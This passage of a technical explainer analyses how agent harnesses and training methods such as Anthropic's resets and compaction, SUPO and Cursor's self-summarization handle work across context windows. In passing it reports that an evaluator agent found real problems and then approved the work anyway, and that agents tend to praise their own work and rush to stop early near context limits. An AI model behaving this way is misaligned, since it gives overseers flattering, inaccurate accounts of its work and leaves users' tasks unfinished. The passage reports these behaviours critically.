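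A plausible explanation is that the model learned to hurry during training. If a training rollout ends when the context window is full, unfinished work earns no reward, so the model learns to finish before the limit. That habit becomes a fault in a harness that compacts or resets the context, because the task can continue past the limit. Training with compactions inside the rollout would remove the incentive. Anthropic hasn't said whether Sonnet 4.5's training rollouts ended at the limit, but this would fit Cognition's trick, since a model told that it has a million tokens has no reason to hurry at 180,000.

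### Opus 4.5 and the end of resets

As the first section mentioned, Anthropic found that the behaviour was gone when it ran the harness with Claude Opus 4.5. It then built a new harness without resets. Each agent worked in one continuous session, and the Agent SDK compacted the history automatically as it grew.

The new harness also divided the work among three agents, whose roles Anthropic describes in its harness-design article:

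- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It stays away from technical detail, because a wrong decision at that stage would carry through to everything built afterwards.
- The generator writes the code in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification.
- The evaluator opens the running app in a browser, clicks through it as a user would and grades each sprint. If any criterion falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

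Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. Anthropic separated the two roles because agents tend to praise their own work. The evaluator also needed tuning, because in early runs it identified real problems and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the same model, Opus 4.5, using a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters on screen didn't respond to the keyboard. The planner in the full harness expanded the same sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable, though unpolished. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much. Prabaker and Wilson put its run at about six hours and $200, which implies that the single agent cost less than $10. Each setup ran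 the request only once, so the comparison can't give a success rate, but because the model was the same, the difference between the playable game and the broken one came from the harness and the money spent on it.

This comparison doesn't test the removal of resets, because both runs used Opus 4.5. The absence of context anxiety in the older harness is weak evidence, because that harness clears the window between sessions and gives a model few chances to show anxiety. The continuous sessions in the new harness are stronger evidence, but the new evaluator could have hidden the problem, since it would fail a sprint that the generator finished early with work missing and send it back. To show that the model alone had made resets unnecessary, Anthropic would also need to run Sonnet 4.5 in the new harness without resets, and its article reports no such run.

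### Opus 4.6 and the end of sprints

Anthropic next tried to simplify the three-agent harness, which was slow and expensive. Its first attempt cut many parts at once. The results got worse, and the engineers couldn't tell which missing parts had mattered, so they switched to removing one component at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work.

With the new model, Anthropic removed the sprints, and the generator built the whole app in one stretch. Anthropic kept the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight from the short request and produced an app with fewer features. The evaluator now graded the work at the end instead of after each sprint. The table shows how the harness changed with each model.

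| Part of the harness | With Sonnet 4.5 | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between windows | Reset, with files | Compaction | Compaction |
| Dividing the work | One feature per session | Sprints, one feature at a time | One continuous build |
| Expanding the request | Initializer's feature list | Planner's specification | Planner's specification |
| Checking the work | The coding agent itself | Evaluator after each sprint | Evaluator after the build |

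Anthropic tested the simplified harness by asking it to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the second round the record button still didn't capture any sound.

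The evidence that Opus 4.6 no longer needed sprints is therefore an engineer's judgement from runs like this one. The article reports no result for Opus 4.5 building the same program without sprints. The lower cost can't be credited to the simpler harness either, because the music program and the game maker are different tasks. The engineer concluded that the evaluator was a waste of money on tasks Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but still helped on tasks at the edge of its ability. The same might be true of sprints, in which case a large enough project would need them again.

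### BrowseComp and the Pokémon notes

The clearest numbers on how Claude models cope with compaction come from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that an agent answers by searching the web. (BrowseComp-Plus, described earlier, uses questions from it.) Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives these results for three models in the same setup:

| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43%, whatever the compaction budget |
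| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% |

Anthropic doesn't define "compaction budget", but it presumably means how far the agent could continue past its first context window. Sonnet 4.5's score did not improve with a larger budget, while Opus 4.5's did. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has become better at choosing what to remember.

The numbers fit that interpretation, but they also fit others. Context anxiety alone could produce the flat line for Sonnet 4.5, because an agent that settles on an answer as soon as its window fills up leaves further budget unused, however good its summaries are. The stronger models may also be better at searching or at noticing that a candidate answer is wrong, and both skills help more when the search can go on longer. Separating these explanations would require each model's score without compaction and the number of compactions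 in its runs. Anthropic gives neither, so the reader can't tell how much of the 41-point difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was there before compaction began. Having Opus 4.6 continue from summaries written by Sonnet 4.5 would be a more direct test.

The same article shows how much the harness matters on this benchmark. In another experiment, Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter tool output before reading it. Across the different setups, its scores ranged from 45% to 84%, nearly as wide a range as the gap between the best and worst models in the compaction test. Anthropic doesn't describe the setups closely enough to explain these differences, but they are a reason not to treat 84% as a measure of the model alone.

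Files helped Sonnet 4.5, although a larger compaction budget had not. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.2% when Anthropic gave it a folder where it could save notes and read them later. The two results come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly, but they are what we would expect if Sonnet 4.5 recorded useful facts as it found them but did badly when it had to condense everything at once near its context limit.

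The difference between an old and a new model is clearer in the notes they kept while playing Pokémon, a video game in which the player travels from town to town, trains creatures for battle and earns badges by beating gym leaders. Anthropic gave its models a memory folder and compared what they had written after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. Its 31 files mostly recorded what other characters said, and two were near-duplicates about the same pair of caterpillar creatures. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as to knock out a certain opponent quickly, before it could put the player's creature to sleep, and to discard unneeded items before entering a dungeon because the bag holds only 20.

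The later notes are more useful because they record what to do next time as well as what happened. But we can't tell from this example whether better notes caused the better play. A model that wins more battles has more lessons to write down, and Opus 4.6 may also read the screen or plan a route better than Sonnet 3.5 did. The comparison spans several generations of models and appears to use one run of each.

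### What changed besides the training

All these comparisons are model swaps, which change the model but keep the harness. Anthropic treats the end of context anxiety as an example of a harness going out of date when the model improves, but doesn't say that training on resets or compaction caused the improvement. Opus 4.5 is also both newer than Sonnet 4.5 and from a more powerful, more expensive product line, so the swap doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

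The harness was less constant than it seems, because Anthropic's API helps decide what text a model sees and treats each model differently. The current version of *Context windows* shows three relevant differences, assuming the defaults it lists also applied when Anthropic ran these experiments.

| What the API does | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the context window | 200,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | One million tokens |
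| Reports the tokens remaining | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Keeps reasoning from earlier turns | No | Yes | Yes |

The count of remaining tokens could matter most. Anthropic lists four models that receive it, all Sonnet or Haiku models, and states that Opus 4.7 and later Opus models don't. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are on neither list. The June 2026 version of the list also named only Sonnet and Haiku models, although several Opus models were out by then, so Opus 4.5 probably never received the count. If so, the move from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 removed the signal that Cognition had found it could manipulate to stop the rushing, and the rushing might have disappeared without any better training. An easy test would be to run Opus 4.5 with the same count inserted by hand.

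Keeping earlier reasoning probably matters less. On Sonnet 4.5, the API drops reasoning from past turns when a new user message arrives, so a long run that follows a single instruction loses little. A run in which the harness keeps sending new messages would lose more. A model that can reread why it made a decision has an advantage there, whether or not it summarises well.

Anthropic doesn't say how much of Opus 4.6's context window it used in the music-program run or on BrowseComp. If the model had the full million tokens, it would have compacted much less often than the earlier models, and part of its improvement would come from the larger window. "The same setup" on BrowseComp may mean that all three models had the same token limit, which would rule out this explanation there.

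Sources also disagree about when context anxiety ended. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson say that Opus 4.5 had it and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6, whereas the company's articles place the change between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. One of those articles says that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed the behaviour, so a milder form may have persisted until the next model. If the talk is right, the anxiety disappeared at the same time as the context window grew fivefold.

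Even so, targeted training probably played some part. Wilson describes a regular cycle in which Anthropic finds something the model does badly, compensates for it in the harness, improves the model on that ability, then removes the workaround. According to the talk, the harness experiments also feed into research on autonomous behaviour during post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. This makes it more likely that Anthropic trained later models against premature stopping, but it isn't clear from the talk how it did so, or whether the training included compactions or resets.

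### Claude models later in 2026

Anthropic says its later models handle long work better, but mostly gives no measurements. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) says Opus 4.7 carries context across sessions more reliably than Opus 4.6. *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says Fable 5 applies a user's instructions and preferences across tasks that take days, where earlier models might lose track and need reminding. Cognition, which had to work around Sonnet 4.5's rushing in 2025, appears in Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, about leaving Fable 5 to work through the night. These pages are promotional, and none separates the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

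Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old rule told Claude to work from the conversation and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. Claude Code also now saves relevant memories by itself, where users once had to add them to a file. The comparison changed the instructions and kept the models the same, within a single generation. It is good evidence that these models don't need most of the old text, but poor evidence about long runs, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the evaluations included tasks that fill a context window.

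As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still advises developers to use the first window to set up tests and scripts, keep notes on progress and record work in git. It also still suggests considering a fresh window instead of compaction, on the grounds that the latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. The guide repeats its warning that Claude may try to finish early near its context limit, with the same sample instruction as a year before.

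Developers can set a token count for the newer models that don't get one automatically. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of all the tokens a task uses, including reasoning and tool results, which helps Claude pace itself and finish in an orderly way. Unlike the older count, it covers the work the developer wants done and needn't match the size of a context window, so a model that slows down as the count runs out is doing what the developer asked.

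Early stopping hasn't disappeared from the newest models. The November guide lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" as one of the ways Haiku 5.5 differs from Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 is one of the models that no longer receive the automatic count of the remaining context window, so that count can't be the cause.

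## SUPO: one reward for both the work and the summaries

OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how they train models to work across context windows. In autumn 2025, Lu, Sun and colleagues from ByteDance, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon described one method in full, SUPO (summarization augmented policy optimization), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*. SUPO treats writing a summary as one more action in the task, so the reward for the finished task trains the summaries along with the searches and the answer. The team presented the method at ACL, a conference on language processing, in July 2026 as *Beyond the Context Window*.

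Ordinary reinforcement learning for agents keeps each rollout in a single context window, a limit that SUPO addresses. If the window fills before the agent answers, the attempt fails, so the model never learns from a success on tasks that need more text than the window holds. Long windows also slow down rollouts, which already take up much of the training time.

### A rollout as a chain of segments

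A SUPO rollout begins with the task prompt, and the model works until the text in its context window passes a threshold, which the team set at 95% of the window. The harness then prompts the model for a summary and restarts the window with the original prompt, word for word, followed by that summary. The summaries divide the rollout into segments, so a rollout with two summaries has three segments. The rollout ends when the model gives its final answer, reaches 100 steps or reaches the limit on summaries. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

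The harness still triggers compaction at a fixed threshold, so the model can influence the timing only by filling its window faster or slower. The poster for *Beyond the Context Window* nevertheless describes SUPO as learning "what/when to summarize". The team also wrote a different summarising instruction for each task. For web research, the instruction was a template with fields for verified facts, dead ends and the exact next action.

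When a tool result pushes the text past the threshold, the harness drops that last call and its result before prompting the model for a summary, so that the summary isn't cut off. In a search task, the agent can repeat the search. In a coding task, the dropped call may have changed a file, and the model would then summarise a history that leaves out the change.

### How the final reward reaches every segment

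Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to raise the average reward, written J. The probability of any particular rollout is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each thing the model writes, given the text in its window at that moment, and the probability of each response from the environment, such as a search result. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out when we ask how a small change in θ would alter the sum. The result is the standard policy gradient:

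$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Here R is the reward, a_t is what the model writes at step t, s_t is the text in its window, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model writes a_t when it sees s_t. 𝔼 is an average over rollouts. Following this gradient makes everything the model wrote in successful rollouts more probable.

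Compaction doesn't disturb the derivation. Once the model has written a summary, a fixed rule determines the next window, and that rule belongs to the environment, so it adds no new term. Only the contents of s_t change. Let x be the task prompt, m_i the summary that closes segment i, and h_t the work since the last compaction. For a rollout with n segments, grouping the steps by segment gives:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{segment } i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, m_{i-1}, h_t) \Big]$$

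The first segment has no earlier summary, so m_0 is empty. In every segment except the last, the final thing the model writes is the summary m_i, and the formula trains it in the same way as a tool call. Each summary therefore appears twice: as output in its own segment, where training changes its probability, and as fixed input in the next. All the segments share the same R. (The main formula in the 2025 paper, read literally, counts each summary once for every tool call in its segment. The poster counts it once, as here.)

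This form lets the team use ordinary training software. Each segment fits in one window and looks like a complete conversation, with a prompt, some tool calls and a closing message. Programs such as VeRL, an open-source reinforcement learning library, already compute the gradient for such conversations. SUPO gives the software a three-segment rollout as three separate examples with the same reward, and adds blank examples so that the total divides evenly into batches.

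### A lost file path

An invented example shows what the shared reward can teach. An agent has to correct a wrong tax rate in a large codebase. In its first segment, it searches dozens of files and finds the rate in billing/legacy/rates.py. Its context window then fills up, so it writes a summary. In the second segment, it has only the prompt and that summary.

SUPO builds on GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times (eight here) and scores each attempt against the others. Suppose four of the eight summaries include the file's name and the other four mention only that the agent found the rate.

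| Summary | Attempts that pass | Attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Names the file | 3 | 1 |
| Omits the file | 1 | 3 |

Half the attempts pass, so the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A passing attempt gets a relative score of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a failing one gets −1. This score, called the advantage, replaces R in the formula for every token the model wrote in both segments. In the three failed attempts whose summaries omitted the path, the agent edited a newer file with a similar name, and training makes those summaries less probable. The advantages add up to 3 − 1 = +2 for summaries that name the file and 1 − 3 = −2 for those that omit it, so the model becomes more likely to write the path down.

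The reward from a single attempt can be misleading. In the one failure with a good summary, the agent opened the right file and mistyped a digit. The −1 applies to the mistyped digit, the file path and the search that found it. In the attempt that passed without the path in its summary, the agent happened to find the file again, so a poor summary gets +1. Such errors cancel out only over many attempts, and the signal weakens when the later work often fails for reasons unrelated to the summary. If naming the file had led to two passes out of four instead of three, the totals would have been about +1 and −1.

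SUPO's single reward makes it hard to divide credit for the final result among the many choices that led to it. The problem grows with the length of the rollout. In a rollout of ten segments, nine summaries share one result. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. RECAP, a later method, gives summaries a separate signal.

Lu and colleagues give an example from their training. The model is given a list of 13 students' heights and must count the pairs in which the later student is taller, calling a function on one pair at a time. Before training, its summary included a running count of 28 but not which pairs it had compared. In the next segment, it resumed much further down the list and answered 43 instead of the correct 57. After training, it also recorded the next pair to compare in its summary, and it got the right answer.

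The credit problem affects this example too. If the untrained agent was working through the list in order, its count should have been 33 when it wrote the summary, so it had already missed five pairs. Even with a summary that recorded its place, the attempt would have failed and earned a zero.

### Keeping long attempts in the training

The team made two further choices that affect how SUPO treats long attempts. The first is to compute the advantage over rollouts rather than segments. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed in three segments each, and the other four fail in one. Over rollouts, the average reward is 0.5 and each success gets an advantage of +1. Over segments, the average rises to 0.75, because 12 of the 16 segments come from successes, and each success gets only about +0.58. Computing the advantage over segments would therefore give less credit to long successful work. In the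 team's tests, it lowered the final score by about 4 points on web research and 6 on function calling.

The other choice is to leave out of training any rollout that runs out of steps or summaries before the model answers. Otherwise, training penalizes long rollouts even when their summaries were good. When the team removed this rule, more rollouts finished within a single segment, and the success rate of those that did write a summary fell to zero. The previous section suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have learned to rush because its training rollouts ended at the limit of the context window. SUPO's result shows that training can produce such a habit, though it doesn't show that this happened to Sonnet.

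Leaving out unfinished attempts doesn't fully solve the problem. The team applied the same rule to its baseline, ordinary GRPO in a single window, and that model still made fewer and fewer tool calls as training went on. A likely reason is that it could learn only from successes short enough to fit in one window.

### Results on three tasks

The team compared SUPO with GRPO without summaries on three kinds of work. CodeGym is a set of synthetic problems that the agent must solve by calling the functions it is given, without writing code. The team trained on 12,800 of these and tested on 128 others. For web research, it used BrowseComp-Plus, with 730 questions for training and the remaining 100 for testing. The third test, on SWE-bench Verified, appears on the poster but not in the 2025 paper. The CodeGym test used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and the other two used ByteDance's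 Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct.

| Task and method | Window × segments allowed | Score before training | Score after training | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym, GRPO | 32K × 1 | 32.0% | 44.5% | 52.1 |
| CodeGym, SUPO | 4K × 8 | 32.8% | 47.7% | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO | 64K × 1 | 28.0% | 39.0% | 6.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO | 64K × 3 | 31.0% | 53.0% | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GRPO | 32K × 1 | 43.6% | 48.0% | 27.8 |
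| SWE-bench Verified, SUPO | 32K × 10 | 46.8% | 55.0% | 74.9 |

On CodeGym, both methods could use up to 32,000 tokens in total. SUPO's lead of 3.2 points is four problems out of 128, which could easily be chance. The more interesting result is that the model did at least as well with a context window one-eighth the size. Most training rollouts were short enough to need no summary.

On the other two tasks, SUPO had more tokens to work with than the baseline, three times as many for web research and ten times as many for coding. The baseline had only 32,000 tokens for SWE-bench Verified, while a 50-turn attempt produces roughly 70,000 by the first section's estimate. Some of SUPO's 7-point gain there probably comes from attempts that no longer ran out of tokens, whether or not the summaries improved.

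### A crossed comparison, with one cell missing

For BrowseComp-Plus, Lu and colleagues also published something close to the crossed comparison described in the first section. They ran the untrained, GRPO and SUPO models under the same set of conditions, with different limits on the number of summaries and with a single window of 192,000 tokens.

| Training | 64K, no summaries | 64K, up to 2 summaries | 64K, up to 23 summaries | One 192K window |
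|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 31% | 37% | 30% |
| GRPO | 39% | 43% | 50% | 46% |
| SUPO | 35% | 53% | 60% | 52% |

The headline gain of 14 points is the difference between SUPO with summaries (53%) and GRPO without them (39%). Giving the GRPO model the same two summaries raises it to 43%, which is 10 points below the SUPO model in the same harness. Without summaries, the SUPO model scores 4 points lower than the GRPO model, so the full gain appears only when SUPO training and summaries are combined.

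The last column suggests that SUPO mainly taught the model to keep searching when it has room, rather than to write and use summaries. In one 192K window, where it needs few summaries or none, the SUPO model scores 52%, almost the same as with summaries. Longer searching would fit its 19 tool calls per question against the baseline's 7. It would also explain why the model does badly in a single 64K window, where long searches run out of space. The table lacks a model trained with ordinary GRPO in a 192K window. If that model also reached about 52%, SUPO's achievement would be to teach long searches using a third of the window, which is still useful because training with short windows takes less compute.

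Lu and colleagues trained the SUPO model with at most two summaries and then allowed more in testing. Its score rose from 53% to 56% with five summaries, 59% with eleven and 60% with 23. Well-trained summarising does carry over to longer runs than the model practised on, as they argue, but extra summaries helped the other two models about as much. The GRPO model, which never trained with summaries, also gained 7 points (43% to 50%), leaving SUPO's lead over it at 10 points, and the untrained model gained 6.

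Each of these scores comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of about 5 points. The training questions come from the same benchmark and use the same collection of documents, and Lu and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with public ones. The CompactionRL study, covered in its own section, later reran SUPO.

### MEM1, ReSum and Context-Folding

Zhou, Qu and colleagues released MEM1 in June 2025, a few months before SUPO. According to Lu and colleagues, a MEM1 agent answers questions and navigates websites while keeping an internal state of constant size. It merges each new result into that state and discards what it no longer needs, and reinforcement learning trains the whole process. The harness does little more than remove the old text. For training, however, MEM1 joins the entire history into one long sequence and masks the text that the model couldn't see at each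 step. The training software must therefore process the full history, even though the agent works in a small window, and Lu and colleagues question whether this can scale past the context window. SUPO avoids this problem by training on each segment separately.

*ReSum* (September 2025) is closer to SUPO. It also cuts a rollout into segments at each summary and can give every segment the reward for the final answer. The main difference is that a separate model writes the summaries, so training teaches the agent to continue from a summary but not to write one. ReSum further trained WebSailor, a family of web-search agents, on only 1,000 questions, and its 30B model scored 18.3% on the English BrowseComp and 33.3% on a Chinese counterpart. The summariser remains part of the harness, which makes the result harder to reproduce. When *ContextPilot* (2026) later used ReSum as a baseline, it had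 to substitute another model because the original summariser wasn't public.

*Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding* (October 2025) describes Context-Folding, in which the agent chooses when to compact. The agent can open a branch to handle a subtask and fold the branch away when it finishes, keeping only a short summary of the outcome. The harness carries out the branching and folding. The training method, FoldPO, adds process rewards for dividing the task sensibly and managing the context well. These rewards give the model feedback on how it worked as well as on the final answer, which should ease the credit problem. However, someone has to decide in advance what good context management looks like.

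SUPO merges the distant history into one block of text, while the summaries in the newer *ECHO* (2026) keep selected earlier turns, each labelled with its source. Training then uses these labels to assign credit to the turns the agent selected.

### A sliding window beats summaries in Agent-R1

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) later compared three ways of handling the history, using *Agent-R1*, their general framework for training agents. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and gave it a tool for running code. The agent either kept its full history, used a sliding window that kept only the original question, the latest tool output and its latest analysis, or had a language model summarise the history as it grew. The sliding window did better than both the full history and the summaries. The paper shows training curves for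 this comparison but gives no final scores.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that keeping only recent evidence gives a cleaner learning signal than keeping an ever-growing history or using "noisy model-generated summaries". They caution that this result is not a general argument against summaries, and conclude that training also has to address the quality of the summaries.

That is a reasonable reading, but the choice of task probably matters at least as much. A school mathematics problem takes few steps and seldom comes close to filling a context window, so summarizing saves little space and can still lose a number that the next step needs. The masking study in the first section similarly found that plain deletion did as well as summaries on short coding runs. Cheng and colleagues also don't make clear whether the reward trained the summaries in their experiment. If it didn't, they were testing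 prompted compaction during training, not SUPO.

Model size is another difference, since SUPO's models had 32 and 36 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion. *ACM* (2026), a later paper on context management, reports a case study with a version of Qwen3-4B and concludes that the effect of managing context becomes measurable only when the model is strong enough to sustain long attempts at hard tasks. If a model fails early for other reasons, you can learn almost nothing about its summaries from the reward, as in the tax-rate example when the later work often goes wrong.

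## Cursor's Composer: self-summarization in a commercial coding model

Lu and colleagues tested SUPO on open research models. Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, uses nearly the same training for Composer, the coding model it offers customers. Cursor calls the method self-summarization. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) presents the first Composer model trained this way. During reinforcement learning, Cursor asked the model for a useful summary whenever its context ran out, which happened several times on hard problems. Cursor said that Composer 1.5 kept its original accuracy as the context length varied, but gave no figures.

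Cursor published a fuller account on 17 March 2026. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Composer works on the task until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens, the trigger.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. Composer thinks about what the summary should contain, in scratch space set aside for this, and then writes it.
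4. Composer continues from a condensed context. This holds the summary and some state: the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

A training rollout can contain several of these cycles. As in SUPO, Cursor applies the final reward to every token Composer wrote, including the summaries. The plan and the list of remaining tasks accompany the summary. The harness probably copies them unchanged, in which case they would survive a poor summary, and that part of Composer's stability would come from ordinary software.

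### Where Cursor's training differs from SUPO

Lu and colleagues wrote a separate summarizing instruction for each kind of task, while Composer's instruction is little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Cursor relies on the reward to train the model to choose what to include in a summary.

The reward itself is also more complicated than SUPO's 1 or 0. In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's research team explains that it depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows good engineering practice. Cursor adds penalties for specific bad habits, such as creating items on a to-do list and leaving them unfinished. It also subtracts a penalty for length:

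$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x is a weighted mix of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q are constants that Cursor chooses. The penalty for one more unit of effort is the derivative, (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as x grows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, it falls from 1 for the first unit to 0.1 for the hundredth. An unnecessary step on an easy task therefore adds much more to the penalty than an extra step on a long one. Cursor doesn't say whether x includes the tokens of a summary. If it does, Composer's summaries may be short partly because of this penalty, as well as because the model is better at judging what matters.

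Unlike ordinary GRPO, Cursor's version does not divide the scores by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts in the tax-rate example pass, four with a reward of 1.00 and four, slightly wordier, with 0.98. The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the division would turn a trivial difference into scores of +1 and −1, as large as the gap between passing and failing. Without the division, the scores stay at +0.01 and −0.01.

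Cursor also keeps overlong rollouts in its training data. Unlike the SUPO team, it saw no benefit from dropping them, at least in small-scale tests. The two findings may not conflict, because SUPO allowed only two summaries per web-research rollout in training, so a long search could easily hit the limit, whereas Cursor says that self-summarization makes overlong rollouts uncommon. Cursor doesn't say how many summaries a rollout may contain.

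### Training in the harness that customers use

Composer learns to summarise in much the same software that will prompt it for summaries after release. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor runs a copy of its product's backend during training and gives the model the same kinds of tools as the deployed version, with a few deliberate exceptions such as stricter checks on tool arguments. To measure progress, Cursor runs the model in a fixed version of the production software.

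This removes the mismatch that METR may have run into when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in scaffolds of its own. It also means that Cursor's results always describe a model and a harness together. The same report gives some idea of how much the harness can matter. Cursor ran other companies' models in its harness on two public benchmarks and printed the developers' own figures next to its results. For nine scores it gives both, and in eight the developer's figure is higher, by between 1.7 and 12.5 points. The largest gap is for GPT-5.3 Codex on Terminal-Bench, at 64.8% in Cursor's harness and 77.3% by OpenAI's account. (OpenAI's safety filters refused three of the tasks in Cursor's run, which explains about 3 points at most.)

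Developers may also pick favourable settings when they report their own models, so these gaps don't isolate the harness's effect. But Composer's scores come only from Cursor's own harness, so some of its lead over a rival model in Cursor's tests could disappear if both ran in a neutral one.

### The comparison with a tuned prompt

Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with prompted compaction on a set of hard software engineering tasks. They describe the prompted baseline as highly tuned. Its prompt is thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. The condensed context it produces averages more than 5,000 tokens, while Composer's own summaries average about 1,000.

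Cassano and Rush ran both methods with a trigger at 80,000 tokens and again at 40,000, which forces more frequent summaries. Both triggers are well below the 200,000-token maximum input that *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives for the later Composer 2.5. They report that self-summarization did significantly better at both triggers on CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark. They say it consistently cut "the error from compaction" by 50% and used a fifth of the tokens.

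Self-summarization also takes less compute. A server that has processed a conversation can store the intermediate computations, known as the KV cache, and reuse them as long as the earlier text doesn't change. Composer's summary request goes at the end of the existing conversation, so the server only has to process the new tokens. A separate summarizer with its own long prompt would have to process the 40,000 or 80,000 tokens again.

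Shorter summaries leave modestly more room for work. Not counting fixed instructions, a window that compacts at 40,000 tokens has 35,000 left after a 5,000-token summary and 39,000 after a 1,000-token one, which is 11% more. If it compacts at 80,000, the difference is 5%. The extra room could explain a small part of the improvement, but it would be surprising if it halved the error.

### What the 50% measures

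Cassano and Rush plot the CursorBench results in a chart but don't define "error from compaction" in the text. The term has two natural readings.

On the first, the error is the score that a model loses because of compaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Composer solves 60% of the tasks without compaction, 50% with the baseline and 55% with its own summaries. Self-summarization then halves the loss, from 10 points to 5. If the baseline had lost only 2 points, the same 50% reduction would recover only 1 point.

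On the second reading, the error is the share of tasks the model fails. That would be a far larger claim, and Cursor's other results make it hard to believe. The finished Composer 2 scores 61.3% on CursorBench, so it fails 38.7% of the tasks. If a model no better than that halved its failures by using self-summaries, the baseline must have failed at least 77.4%. A carefully tuned summariser is unlikely to cause that many failures.

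So the first reading is probably right, and it depends on a score without compaction, or with a window long enough that compaction rarely happens. Cassano and Rush don't report that score in the text. It would show how much performance there was to lose to compaction, and whether the training had a second effect. They say self-summarization lets Composer learn from attempts much longer than its context window. As with SUPO, this may mainly teach the model to keep working for longer. If Composer in a long window also beat an otherwise similar model that had never practised summarising, practice on long tasks would explain some of the improvement.

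The first reading is also hard to reconcile with Cursor's claim about Composer 1.5. If a model keeps its original accuracy at every context length, compaction adds no error, whereas a 50% reduction leaves half the error from compaction in place. The earlier claim may have covered only milder limits, or been only approximately true.

The baseline could also have done worse partly because Composer had no practice with its summaries, even if they contained everything that mattered. Cassano and Rush don't say which model wrote them, but Composer presumably had to continue from them. It had trained on short summaries of its own, and the baseline's were long and in an unfamiliar format. Running a version of Composer trained without self-summarization on both kinds of summary would separate the effect of this training from the quality of the summaries. Cursor has published no such test, and outsiders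 can't easily run one because CursorBench is private. The closest outside evidence comes from *CompactionRL* (2026), which trained open GLM models with compaction and is the subject of the next section.

### Scores across Composer versions

CursorBench consists of tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. Its requests are vaguer than those in public benchmarks (a median of 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055), and the changes are larger (a median of 181 lines, against 7 to 10). This makes it better suited than SWE-bench Verified to studying the effects of compaction. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives these scores, all from Cursor's harness. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the open model on which Cursor built Composer 2.

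| Model | Trained by Cursor to self-summarise | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 1 | No | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | Yes | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | Yes | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Cursor introduced self-summarization in Composer 1.5, which scored 6.2 points higher than Composer 1 on CursorBench. Cursor built both on the same pretrained model but used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5, so the gain has at least two possible causes. Composer 2, which was also trained to self-summarize, scored a further 17.1 points higher. It had a new base model and extra pretraining on code. Most of the progress in this series must therefore have come from something other than the introduction of self-summarization, though the summaries may have improved.

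### The Doom summary

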